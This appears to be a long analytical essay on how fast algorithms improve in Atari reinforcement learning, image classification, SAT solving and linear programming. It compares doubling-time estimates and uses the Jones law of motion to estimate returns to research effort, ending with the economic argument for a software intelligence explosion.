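Over the same five years, a doubling time of 11 months would have made agents nearly 50 times as sample-efficient. Researchers could increase the number of samples they used much faster than this because simulated experience had become so much faster to process. DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, while MuZero, running on tens of specialised processors in 2019, took 12 hours to process 20 billion.

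The best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples and half from better algorithms and more computation. This split is uncertain because each trend is based on few data points. It also assumes that the contributions are separable, but older algorithms might not have benefited from the extra samples. DQN's training curve, for example, does not clearly show that billions more frames would have helped it.

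### How reliable are the Atari figures?

Sample efficiency on Atari improved unevenly. C51 appeared more than a year and a half after Dueling DQN and was only marginally more sample-efficient, so there was almost no progress in 2016. Sample efficiency then improved quickly in 2017 and 2018, as researchers refined C51's approach and combined it with other techniques. Dorner found no new sample-efficiency record on the full set of 57 games after 2018.

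When records change this rarely, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the fitting rule. Suppose agents published in January of three successive years need 100 million, 25 million and 30 million frames to reach a target. The record is then 100, 25 and 25 million. Fitting all three record values gives a doubling time of 12 months, but fitting only the first two, between which the record improved, gives 6 months. For the C51 target, the record changed once in three years, and the estimates range from 1.2 to 42.6 months. The estimates for the other targets vary by at most a factor of two.

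Missing results could bias the trend in either direction. MuZero reached a median score of 731% after 200 million frames in 2019, but Dorner left it out because he could not obtain its training curve. His search also favoured the most cited papers, and he chose popular benchmarks, which raises the same concern about selection as ImageNet does.

The training curves are noisy. Dorner used the first point at which each curve crossed the target, so a lucky fluctuation can make an agent seem to need fewer samples than it does, and an error in one curve can leave the record wrong for years. Published curves also rarely reached the scores that the same papers reported for their finished agents. This gap was especially large for DQN, so later progress could look faster than it was.

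A more fundamental difficulty is that early developers were trying to get high scores rather than save samples. Rainbow, for example, was a 2017 agent that combined several improvements to DQN. Researchers later changed only its settings, mainly to make it learn more often from stored experience, and according to Dorner this made it more than ten times as sample-efficient when training data were scarce. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that a simple change let existing algorithms match newer, supposedly data-efficient ones, often with much less computation. On some games, such as Pong, the existing algorithms needed only 5% to 10% of the data that people had assumed.

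Retuning an old agent counts as progress by Dorner's definition, because the retuned agent needs fewer samples. But the gains shrink after the first tuning for sample efficiency, and the tuned settings often do not carry over to new tasks. Retuning affects the Atari doubling times above less than it affects later results, because the retuned versions of Rainbow were tested on 26 games and Dorner's fit uses all 57.

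Dorner's figures, like the estimates for image classification, cover only the final training run. For OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, a rerun with the finished design took less than a third as long as the original training, during which the developers kept changing the network. Dorner also warns that progress may be slower in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, because better exploration cannot help there. Companies that cannot let an untrained robot experiment may have to rely on such recordings.

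### Atari with two hours of play

After 2019, much of the work on sample efficiency moved to the Atari 100k benchmark, which uses 26 of the easier games. It allows 100,000 steps per game, or a little under two hours of play, about as much practice as the human tester had. Researchers usually compare scores after this fixed number of steps, so most of their results do not directly show how many samples an agent saved.

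SimPLe, the first agent designed for this benchmark, learned to predict the next frames of a game and practised on its own predictions. Agents that learn to predict their environment are called model-based. SimPLe's median score was only 14%, and agents that did not learn such a model soon overtook it.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to exceed the tester's median score on this budget. They built it on MuZero, which compresses each screen into a list of numbers, predicts how the list will change and searches through possible future moves. With only 100,000 steps, MuZero's median was 23%. EfficientZero reached 109% after three main changes:

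- It trains its predictions against the compressed version of the next real screen. This provides hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, while the reward provides only one.
- It predicts the total reward over several steps. In Pong, for example, it is hard to tell exactly when a motionless player will lose the point but easy to tell that it will happen soon.
- It uses its current model to correct value estimates based on old experience, which a less skilled version of the agent had collected.

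In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reached a similar level without searching through future moves. Their agent, BBF, uses a larger network and learns more often from stored experience. DreamerV3, also from 2023, trains on sequences generated by its learned model. It performs worse on Atari 100k but works on a much wider range of tasks. Wang and colleagues then extended EfficientZero to robot control and improved its Atari results. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes a successor to DreamerV3.

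| Agent | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 112% | 49% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |

All rows except the last come from Wang and colleagues. Their averages for EfficientZero V2 do not quite match the game scores in the same table, which give a mean of 268% and a median of about 124%. EfficientZero V2 leads BBF on either set of averages, although BBF scores higher on 10 of the 26 games. For DreamerV3, *DyMoDreamer* lists a mean of 125%, while Wang and colleagues give 112% and have no score for one game.

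Even the best agents fail at some games. EfficientZero V2 scores zero on Freeway, in which a chicken must cross a busy road. The game gives no reward until the chicken gets across, and an agent that moves at random almost never does. On Seaquest, the human tester scored about 42,000 and EfficientZero V2 about 2,000.

Agents may also be overfitted to the benchmark, since researchers have designed them around the same 26 games for years. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games and found them harder, but BBF's advantage over DQN was about as large, and most of its design choices helped even more than on the original 26.

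Improvement in the best results seems to have slowed since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. Its own agent, EMERALD, performs about as well as earlier model-based agents that do not search through future moves, but trains more efficiently. Other researchers still use large numbers of samples. The agents in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) train on 200 million frames per game, as many as DQN.

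### Paying for samples with computation

Agents such as DQN store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per environment step. It is 0.25 for DQN, or one update every four steps, and 8 for BBF. BBF therefore makes 32 times as many updates per step, each on a much larger network.

Raising the replay ratio alone often makes an agent worse, because its network fits the earliest experience too closely and loses the ability to learn from later experience. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that a few of the network's parameters can grow very large while most barely change.

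They also describe how an agent's estimates can reinforce themselves. An agent estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is slightly below 1. Consecutive screens look alike, so a reward for moving left also raises the estimated value of moving left on the next screen, which in turn raises the first estimate. If the agent keeps replaying a single step with reward r, its estimate approaches r/(1 − γ). The agent can therefore value one point at about 33 with γ = 0.97, and at about 333 with γ = 0.997.

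BBF counters the effects of frequent updates with periodic resets. After every 40,000 updates, it moves the early layers of its network halfway towards random values and fully re-randomizes the later layers, while keeping the stored experience. After each reset it also raises γ gradually from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at first and 74% at the end, so the agent learns about near rewards before distant ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important component, followed by the higher replay ratio.

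As with the training tricks for CIFAR-10, the value of an improvement depends on what else is in the program. Dorner credits part of the earlier progress to NoisyNets, a technique that adds adjustable noise to the network so that the agent tries more actions. Schwarzer and colleagues removed it from BBF without a significant loss in performance, which reduced the number of operations in each pass through the network by a factor of 2.5.

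Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange of samples for computation on simulated robots. For a fixed score, they found that the number of steps D depends on the replay ratio σ approximately as follows:

D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is the number of steps the agent needs no matter how often it learns from them, and α and β depend on the task and score. Computation is proportional to the size of the network, the number of examples in each update, and the total number of updates, σ × D.

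For example, with D_min = 50,000, β = 100,000 and α = 1, the results would be:

| Replay ratio | Steps needed | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 75,000 | 300,000 |
| 8 | 62,500 | 500,000 |

Raising the ratio of updates to steps from 1 to 2 reduces the steps needed by a third and increases the updates by a third, while raising it from 4 to 8 reduces the steps by only a sixth and increases the updates by two-thirds. Both changes would count as algorithmic progress in a comparison based only on steps, even though the algorithm is the same.

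Using a larger network is another way to save samples. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that agents need the least data when developers divide extra computation between a larger network and a higher replay ratio. Putting it all into either one requires substantially more data for the same score.

The cost per sample varies widely even among agents with the same budget of 100,000 steps. Schwarzer and colleagues give the training times from which these figures follow:

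| Agent | GPU-hours per game | GPU-seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| BBF, replay ratio 8 | 5 | 0.18 |
| SR-SPR, replay ratio 16 | 6 | 0.22 |
| EfficientZero | 34 | 1.2 |
| IRIS | 84 | 3.0 |

EfficientZero also used about 512 processor cores, and its GPUs may have differed from the A100s that the other agents used. IRIS, a model-based agent from 2022, trained on half an A100 for a week to learn from as much gameplay as a person could play in two hours.

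Some methods save samples without using much more computation. BBF, which builds on SR-SPR, reaches human-level performance in about a fifth as many steps and uses nearly the same amount of computation over the full 100,000 steps. This is stronger evidence of algorithmic progress than a comparison with DQN, because it shows both sample use and computation. Performance here means the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and so leaves out the most extreme games.

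More recent gains have required much more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their predictions. At a replay ratio of 2, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is human level, but took about eight times as much computation. A single network widened to a similar total size scored 0.72, worse than the original, and took 14 times as much computation.

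Raising BBF's replay ratio may be a better use of the computing budget. Going from 2 to 8 takes about four times as much computation, and Schwarzer and colleagues reported a score above 1 at a ratio of 8 in 2023. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their agent to benefit from a higher ratio too, but lacked the computing resources to test it. Since scores can differ between laboratories, a fair test would have one laboratory run both agents with the same total computation.

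### A rough update of the trend

None of the later studies discussed here repeats Dorner's fit with newer agents. Some do report how many samples a new agent needs to match an old one, which allows a rough calculation of the doubling time. Each row below uses only a starting point and an end point:

| Comparison | Games | Reduction in samples | Months between publications | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
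| DQN (2015) to EfficientZero (2021) | 26 | about 500 times | 81 | 9 months |
| DQN (2015) to BBF (2023) | 55 | 128 to 500 times | 99 | 11 to 14 months |
| Rainbow (2017) to BBF (2023) | 55 | about 20 times | 67 | 16 months |

For the first row, Ye and colleagues compared EfficientZero with DQN after 200 million frames. The match is approximate, since EfficientZero had the higher median (109% against 96%) but the lower mean (194% against 220%). The second row has a range because Schwarzer and colleagues give two figures. BBF after two hours roughly matches DQN after 256 hours in one comparison and DQN with 500 times as much data in another. The third row compares BBF after one million steps with Rainbow after 20 million.

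These results fit Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months well, even though the later studies use different games and averages. But retuning explains an unknown part of the gain. Changing Rainbow's settings alone made it more than ten times as efficient with scarce data, so new ideas may account for much less than the factor of 20 in the last row.

The trend also looks much weaker if we count updates. DQN makes 12.5 million updates in 50 million steps, while BBF makes 800,000 in 100,000 steps. If BBF matches DQN's performance after 50 million steps, the number of updates fell by a factor of 16 in just over eight years, halving every 25 months. If BBF only matches DQN's performance after 256 hours, the factor is about 4 and the halving time is 47 months. BBF's updates use a much larger network, so total operations may have fallen far less than the number of updates, or even risen.

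For robot control from pictures, Dorner's average doubling time of 5 months for sample efficiency is unlikely to have lasted. He calculated that if the trend continued on one walking task, within six and a half years an agent would need only one sample, which is almost certainly impossible. By early 2024, an agent on that trend would have needed about 200 samples, a fifth of one attempt at the task. Wang and colleagues were then still giving agents 100,000 steps on this task, and their best agent scored 889 out of 1,000.

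## The four rates side by side

In 2024, Erdil and colleagues compiled one doubling time for each field. The table below lists each figure with the uncertainty its source reported and the kind of evidence behind the figure. "Measured" means the figure follows fairly directly from observed samples or running times.

| Field | Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Annual factor | Stated uncertainty | Data source |
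|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Training compute | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5 | 4 to 25 months (95% interval) | Inferred: model fitted to 124 published classifiers |
| Atari games | Training samples | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 2.1 | 10 to 18 months, depending on target score | Measured: published training curves |
| SAT solving | Running time | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 1.4 | None | Inferred: counts of solved instances, plus Moore's law |
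| Linear programming | Running time | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.12 | None | Measured: old and new solvers on 56 instances |

Over ten years, these rates would multiply efficiency by about 10,000 in image classification, 1,900 on Atari, 32 in SAT solving and 3 in linear programming. This order is uncertain because, at the slow end of its interval, image classification would gain a factor of 28, slightly less than SAT solving.

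The periods in the compilation differ slightly from those in the original studies. The SAT solvers date from 1996 to 2019, but the difference doesn't affect the doubling time, which is based on Moore's law. For linear programming, Erdil and colleagues counted 20 years instead of 19, so the table gives a doubling time of 6.3 years rather than six. The Atari study included papers from 2020, but the last efficiency record it found was from 2018.

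### What can be compared

All four rates describe how fast researchers reduced the need for some resource, so we can say that training compute for image classifiers fell faster than running time for linear programs. But the faster fall doesn't mean that vision researchers were more productive or saved more money.

A developer trains a classifier once and can then use it millions of times, whereas a solver has to do its work again for every instance. A solver's running time is therefore most comparable to the compute a trained classifier needs for each image. Hernandez and Brown found that this compute halved every 15 months, which is still much faster than the rate for linear programming but closer to the rate for SAT.

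The fields were also at different stages. The image classification and Atari series each begin with the program that made deep learning popular on that task, while the linear programming series begins more than 50 years after Dantzig introduced the simplex method. Bixby's figures for 1987 to 2001, when commercial linear programming software was young, imply a doubling time of 17 months, almost the same as Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for image classification. Some of the difference between the learning and solver rates may therefore be due to the maturity of the fields.

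Averages also hide differences of several orders of magnitude between instances. Grace reproduces João Marques-Silva's comparison of five SAT solvers. On one instance, the 1994 solver took 311 seconds and the 1996 solver took 0.02, a speedup by a factor of about 15,500. On another, the time fell from 13.6 seconds to 0.22, a factor of 62. Two of the nine instances were not solved by any solver up to 2008 within the 1,800-second limit. Grace could not tell whether all the solvers had run on the same hardware.

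### Grace's survey of six domains

In a 2013 report that she calls a collection of first glances, Grace collected existing records of progress in SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Her main conclusion is that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware did.

Most of these records do not yield a doubling time. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points (the standard chess rating) a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades. Grace attributes roughly half of each gain to hardware, though the chess estimates are noisy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a later study by Adamczewski, which found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software to chess progress. The largest number anyone had factored into primes grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s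 to 222 digits. But the computing time behind these factoring records had risen about 10,000-fold since 1990, and Grace found no good way to separate the contribution of algorithms.

Her SAT data are more useful here, because they provide a rough check on the two-year figure. She took 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, and compared the fastest time that any solver achieved on each. On average, an instance took 35% less time two years later, which implies a doubling time of 3.2 years. The pace varied a great deal, from 4.8 years in the first two-year period to 1.6 in the second, when the organisers also changed the hardware. (Her summary gives 5% to 15% a year for SAT, but her tables show 19% for these instances and 12% to 29% for random ones.)

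Progress was probably somewhat faster than the 3.2-year rate. Grace notes that her average gives too much weight to instances that solvers happened to finish quickly the first time, which understates progress. The average also leaves out instances that went from unsolved to solved.

Harder instances improved faster:

| Time in the earlier competition | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 7.4 years |
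| 1 to 100 seconds | 4.6 years |
| Over 100 seconds | 2.5 years |

Chance could explain part of this pattern, because an instance that took unusually long in the first competition would tend to take less time in the second even without better solvers.

Grace warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly. The physics examples, for instance, came from a report that argued for large-scale simulation. She therefore trusts competitions more than comparisons designed after seeing the progress, and for SAT solvers those comparisons show much faster gains than competitions do. All four rates in the table come from retrospective studies, mostly of popular benchmarks, so they probably overstate how fast algorithms improve in general.

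The survey is also dated. Grace saw steeply diminishing gains in accuracy across much of machine learning, but AI Impacts, a research group that summarises her findings online, cautions that its summary does not cover developments since 2013 and that progress in machine learning had sped up by 2017.

### Why one field has no single rate

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) describes a problem where the rate of progress depends on the size of the input. Given a list of numbers, the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. If a shop's daily profits are 2, −5, 4, −1 and 3, the best run is the last three days, which total 6.

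In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed a brute-force method that tries every possible first and last day and adds up each run from scratch. For n days, this takes on the order of n³ operations. In 1982 Kadane found a method that goes through the list once. For each day, it finds the highest total of any run ending that day, which is the larger of the day's profit alone and that profit plus the previous day's highest total. In the example, these totals are 2, −3, 4, 3 and 6, and the largest is the answer. This takes on the order of n operations, a reduction by a factor of about n².

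Ignoring constant factors, the gains and doubling times are:

| Numbers in the list | Brute force | Kadane | Gain | Doubling time, 1977–1982 | Doubling time, 1977–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 3.0 months | 26 months |
| 1 million | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 1.5 months | 13 months |
| 1 billion | 10²⁷ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 1.0 month | 9 months |

The same discovery therefore gives a doubling time of from one month to more than two years, depending on the column. The doubling times in the last column grow as time passes, because any method has to read all n numbers and so nobody can improve on order n.

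The largest gains are also somewhat hypothetical. At a billion operations a second, brute force needs one second for a list of 1,000 numbers but about 32 years for a list of a million. Nobody would have run the longer calculation by brute force, so Kadane's method made it possible rather than reducing computation that people were already doing.

For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculate a gain of 15 times with 100 items and about 4 million times with 100 million. Not every improvement depends so strongly on size, but with real solvers, the largest linear programs have also gained more than the average one. Training methods for language models can also save more at larger scale.

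### Sherry and Thompson's survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson studied how fast algorithms improve across computer science. They chose 11 areas, such as cryptography, databases and robotics, and looked for one textbook from each area for every decade since the 1960s. From the 57 textbooks they found, they identified 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms for one problem, and traced each family's history through more than 1,100 research papers. Choosing problems that textbook writers considered important avoids much of the bias that Grace describes, although problems with interesting solutions may still be more likely to appear in textbooks.

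An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case number of operations for large inputs, as Kadane's did. On average, a family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson could calculate yearly rates for 110 families, and compared them with a standard measure of processor speed:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
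|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

The median is not typical of most families. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s, but that share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest this may be because some algorithms were already optimal, the easy ideas had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods.

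Linear programming's rate of 12% a year is close to the survey's median for problems of size one million, while the rates for image classification and Atari are far above the median at every size. But the survey covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so it could not have included either learning field.

The method would also rank SAT solving and linear programming very differently. Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no progress, because large worst-case problems would still take too long to solve. Both DPLL and CDCL take exponential time on the hardest formulas, so replacing DPLL with CDCL would count as no progress, even though CDCL solves far more instances in practice. In linear programming, the common versions of simplex can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but barrier methods cannot, so the method would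 count the arrival of barrier methods as an enormous improvement.

Ignoring constant factors usually makes little difference. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the gains were nearly identical to those calculated without constants. Fast matrix multiplication is a well-known exception. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, because the constants are so large.

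Two later studies show that measured progress depends heavily on which resource is measured and whether answers must be exact. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of families have seen no improvement in how their memory use grows with problem size. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) finds that accepting approximate answers can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger.

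Ho and colleagues write that, in the earlier literature, algorithmic progress often amounts to doubling the available compute every one to two years. Of the four central estimates in the table, only the SAT solving estimate falls in that range.

### Which series could be updated

SAT solving has the weakest of the four figures but would be the easiest to measure again. When Fichte and colleagues looked for old solvers, they learned that the author of siege had retired and its source code seemed to be lost. A copy of BerkMin, another successful early solver, turned up in a backup but would not run on modern Linux because it needed outdated system libraries. Some of the solvers they had code for crashed or solved fewer instances when compiled for 64-bit systems, so the researchers compiled them for 32-bit systems instead.

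Since then, Audemard and co-authors have built an archive that can compile and run almost every SAT solver ever released. It uses Docker, which packages a program with the system libraries it needs. A researcher could use the archive to time old and new solvers on one computer and calculate a doubling time from the results.

The linear programming comparison with 2001 is harder to repeat because the leading solvers are commercial. Without the source code, outsiders need a surviving copy of the old version and a licence to run it. Extending the series beyond 2020 is more practical, because anyone with the 2020 versions could run them against current ones on the same processor and report methods for graphics processors separately.

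Dorner relied on published training curves because results in reinforcement learning are hard to reproduce. Adding newer agents this way would require curves for all 57 Atari games, and most recent work on sample efficiency covers only 26. It would be better to run a few old and new agents until each reaches DQN's score. That would also show how much computation each agent used, which the published curves do not.

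Updating the rate for image classification requires the accuracy and training compute of many recent classifiers. Papers with Code, a website that collected published results and linked them to code, was a convenient source for the accuracy figures. According to the course provider Coursera, the site closed in July 2025 but its data remain public. However, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes the loss of historical benchmark tables and links to code as not fully recoverable, so anyone planning an update would need to check what the surviving copies contain.

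Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered to continue the work, but its leaderboards accept only models on its platform. In May 2026, one of its employees launched a new version of PapersWithCode. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reports that the new site has about 3,000 results so far, starting with models that the company's software library supports.

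Software can also extract results from papers, as *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) does for one branch of the field. The main risk is combining results from incompatible tests, which even people find hard to tell apart. The project also shows that papers often compare new methods with weak versions of old ones. For one dataset, the best published score for a simple type of network beat every more elaborate method in 57% of the papers that used it. A series built from such comparisons would overstate progress, as retuning Rainbow showed for Atari.

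None of these sites solves the problem of estimating training compute. Researchers could instead retrain recent classifiers and count the operations, as Hernandez and Brown did, but this requires the training code. *Position* (2026), a study of five major machine learning and vision conferences, found that the share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025. It also observes that much recent progress seems to come from large general-purpose models whose developers publish the trained network but not always the training code or data. A researcher with only the trained network can test its accuracy but cannot work out how much compute its training used.

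## From rates of progress to returns on research effort

A doubling time shows how fast a field's algorithms improved, but not how much research the improvement took. Computer chips are the standard example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that keeping up with Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributes about one eighteenth as much to each doubling of chip density. The paper also finds that across many industries and firms, research effort rose substantially while its productivity fell sharply.

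Something similar may have happened in the four fields. The efficiency of image classifiers doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, but the number of people publishing on the subject grew several hundredfold. Erdil and colleagues therefore compared each field's progress with the growth of its research community. Their central estimates suggest that doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency in all four fields, but each estimate relies on a single growth figure. In computer chess, where the data were much better, doubling the effort less than doubled efficiency.

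### The Jones law of motion

Erdil and colleagues used an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, so the left side is its growth rate. The terms on the right are:

- θ, a constant that sets the overall pace.
- A^(−β), which describes how progress gets harder as a field advances. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half as much growth each time efficiency doubles. If β is 0, progress never gets harder.
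- I^λ, the effect of research input I, such as the number of researchers at work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, they raise it only 1.41 times, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, and it takes four times as many researchers to restore it. Two doublings of research input therefore sustain one doubling of efficiency. In general, efficiency grows steadily only if λ × g_I = β × g_A, where g_I and g_A are the continuous growth rates of research input and efficiency. This gives

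r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

Economists call r the returns to research effort. It is the number of doublings of efficiency that follow, in the long run, from one doubling of cumulative research input. The connection with cumulative input is easiest to see when λ is 1, because the equation then has the solution

A^β = A₀^β + βθ × (total research input since the start)

Once A is far above its starting value A₀, doubling the total input multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/β), which is 2^r.

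Progress can get harder even when r is above 1. If chip density doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled about 22 times. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, so r is roughly 5. Improvements became harder to find, but not by much relative to how far chips had advanced.

### Why the threshold is 1

Improving an algorithm does not normally create more people to work on the next improvement. It could if AI systems did the research, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many copies of a system that needs half as much computation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this case with the equation I = cA, where c is the fixed amount of hardware. The Jones law then becomes

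(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Better algorithms make further improvements harder to find, but they also provide more researchers to look for them. If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, growth slows down. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months:

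| λ | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 10.1 months | 2.5 months |

With r = 1.25, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into about 75 months, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. No algorithm can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, but until that point progress would keep accelerating. This is the basic argument for a software intelligence explosion.

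Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but r alone does not determine how quickly this happens. With λ = 0.25 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.25, but the tenth doubling would still take 8.8 months. Forecasting the pace therefore requires separate values for λ and β.

The threshold is 1 only if A measures how much research a given amount of hardware can do. Epoch AI acknowledges that training compute for image classifiers and samples for game-playing agents do not measure this exactly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalize the condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their version, growth accelerates if the product of three quantities is above 1: r, how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. The simple model also leaves out the computing power that researchers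 need for experiments.

### Four estimates from four growth figures

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting unique authors in OpenAlex, an open database that labels academic papers with the concepts they cover. For image classification, they used papers labelled with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". For the other fields, they used the single labels "reinforcement learning", "boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming".

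The only data available on progress was one average doubling time per field, which is too little to fit the Jones law in the usual way. The law has three unknown constants, so even without random variation, fitting it requires knowing how much efficiency grew in at least three separate periods.

They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior and gives more weight to the values that make the observed data likely. To work out how likely the data were, they added random variation to the Jones law:

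dA/A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ dt + σ × A^(−β/2) × I^(λ/2) dW

The term dW is a random shock, and σ sets its typical size. Research effort sets how fast the process in this equation runs. A field with more effective research goes through more steps in a year, so it makes more progress on average, and its progress also varies more at random.

For both β and λ, Erdil and colleagues chose a half-Cauchy prior, a distribution over positive numbers with a median of 1 and a very long tail, which puts 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The implied prior for r also has a median of 1, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. They updated these priors on a single observation for each field, such as the ninefold gain in linear programming over 20 years. The naive estimates in the last column divide the growth in efficiency by the growth in the number of authors.

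| Field | Median r | 90% interval | Naive r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solving | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

One observation narrowed the range for r from a factor of more than 1,000 to a factor of 3 for image classification and 13 for linear programming. Much of this precision comes from the assumptions. Erdil and colleagues chose the prior for θ so that efficiency and research input would typically both grow exponentially from the start. When both grow this way, the ratio of their growth rates is close to r. The interval for image classification is the narrowest, probably because both quantities grew so much that the starting conditions hardly matter.

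The observation gives little information about β and λ separately. For image classification, the 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 4.05 for β and from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ. These ranges are too wide to predict how fast progress would accelerate, even if r were known to be above 1.

### What the author counts imply

Dividing each field's efficiency growth by its naive r gives the growth in authors that Erdil and colleagues must have used. The growth rates below are continuous:

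| Field | Efficiency growth per year | Author growth per year | Authors at the end relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 92% | 64% | about 600 times (10 years) |
| Reinforcement learning | 76% | 46% | 6 times (4 years) |
| SAT solving | 35% | 8% | 6 times (21 years) |
| Linear programming | 11% | 7% | 4 times (20 years) |

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than image classifiers, but SAT solving has the highest r because its research community grew only about an eighth as fast as image classification's. The number of authors grew at almost the same rate in SAT solving and linear programming, so the difference between their naive estimates, 4.17 and 1.51, comes almost entirely from their doubling times of 2 and 6.3 years.

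The 600-fold increase for image classification is a doubtful measure of growth in research effort. Few vision papers used deep learning in 2012, so the count includes many researchers who were already working on vision and changed their methods. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a low base. If the total number of vision researchers had grown by 20% a year, for example, the naive r would be 4.6 instead of 1.45.

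The number of authors writing about linear programming could easily grow faster or slower than the effort spent improving solvers. Many papers on the subject apply linear programming to problems such as scheduling and don't improve the solvers. Companies develop the leading solvers, and their engineers don't have to publish their work.

### How much depends on the doubling time

The estimates use one doubling time per field, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty in the doubling times themselves. The next table keeps the growth of authors the same and uses other doubling times from earlier sections:

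| Field | Doubling time | Basis | Naive r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 4 months | Fast end of the 95% interval | 3.3 |
| | 9 months | Central estimate | 1.45 |
| | 16 months | Networks retrained to AlexNet's accuracy | 0.82 |
| | 25 months | Slow end of the 95% interval | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | DQN's score | 1.66 |
| | 18 months | C51's score | 1.0 |
| SAT solving | 2 years | Solved instances and Moore's law | 4.17 |
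| | 3.2 years | Competition times, 2007–2011 | 2.6 |
| | 4.6 years | Hardware speed-up borrowed from linear programming | 1.8 |
| | 7.5 years | Hardware speed-up from clock speed alone | 1.1 |

The number of authors may have grown at a different rate in the shorter periods behind some of these figures, so the results are rough. But they show that choosing between two respectable studies of image classification is enough to move r across the threshold.

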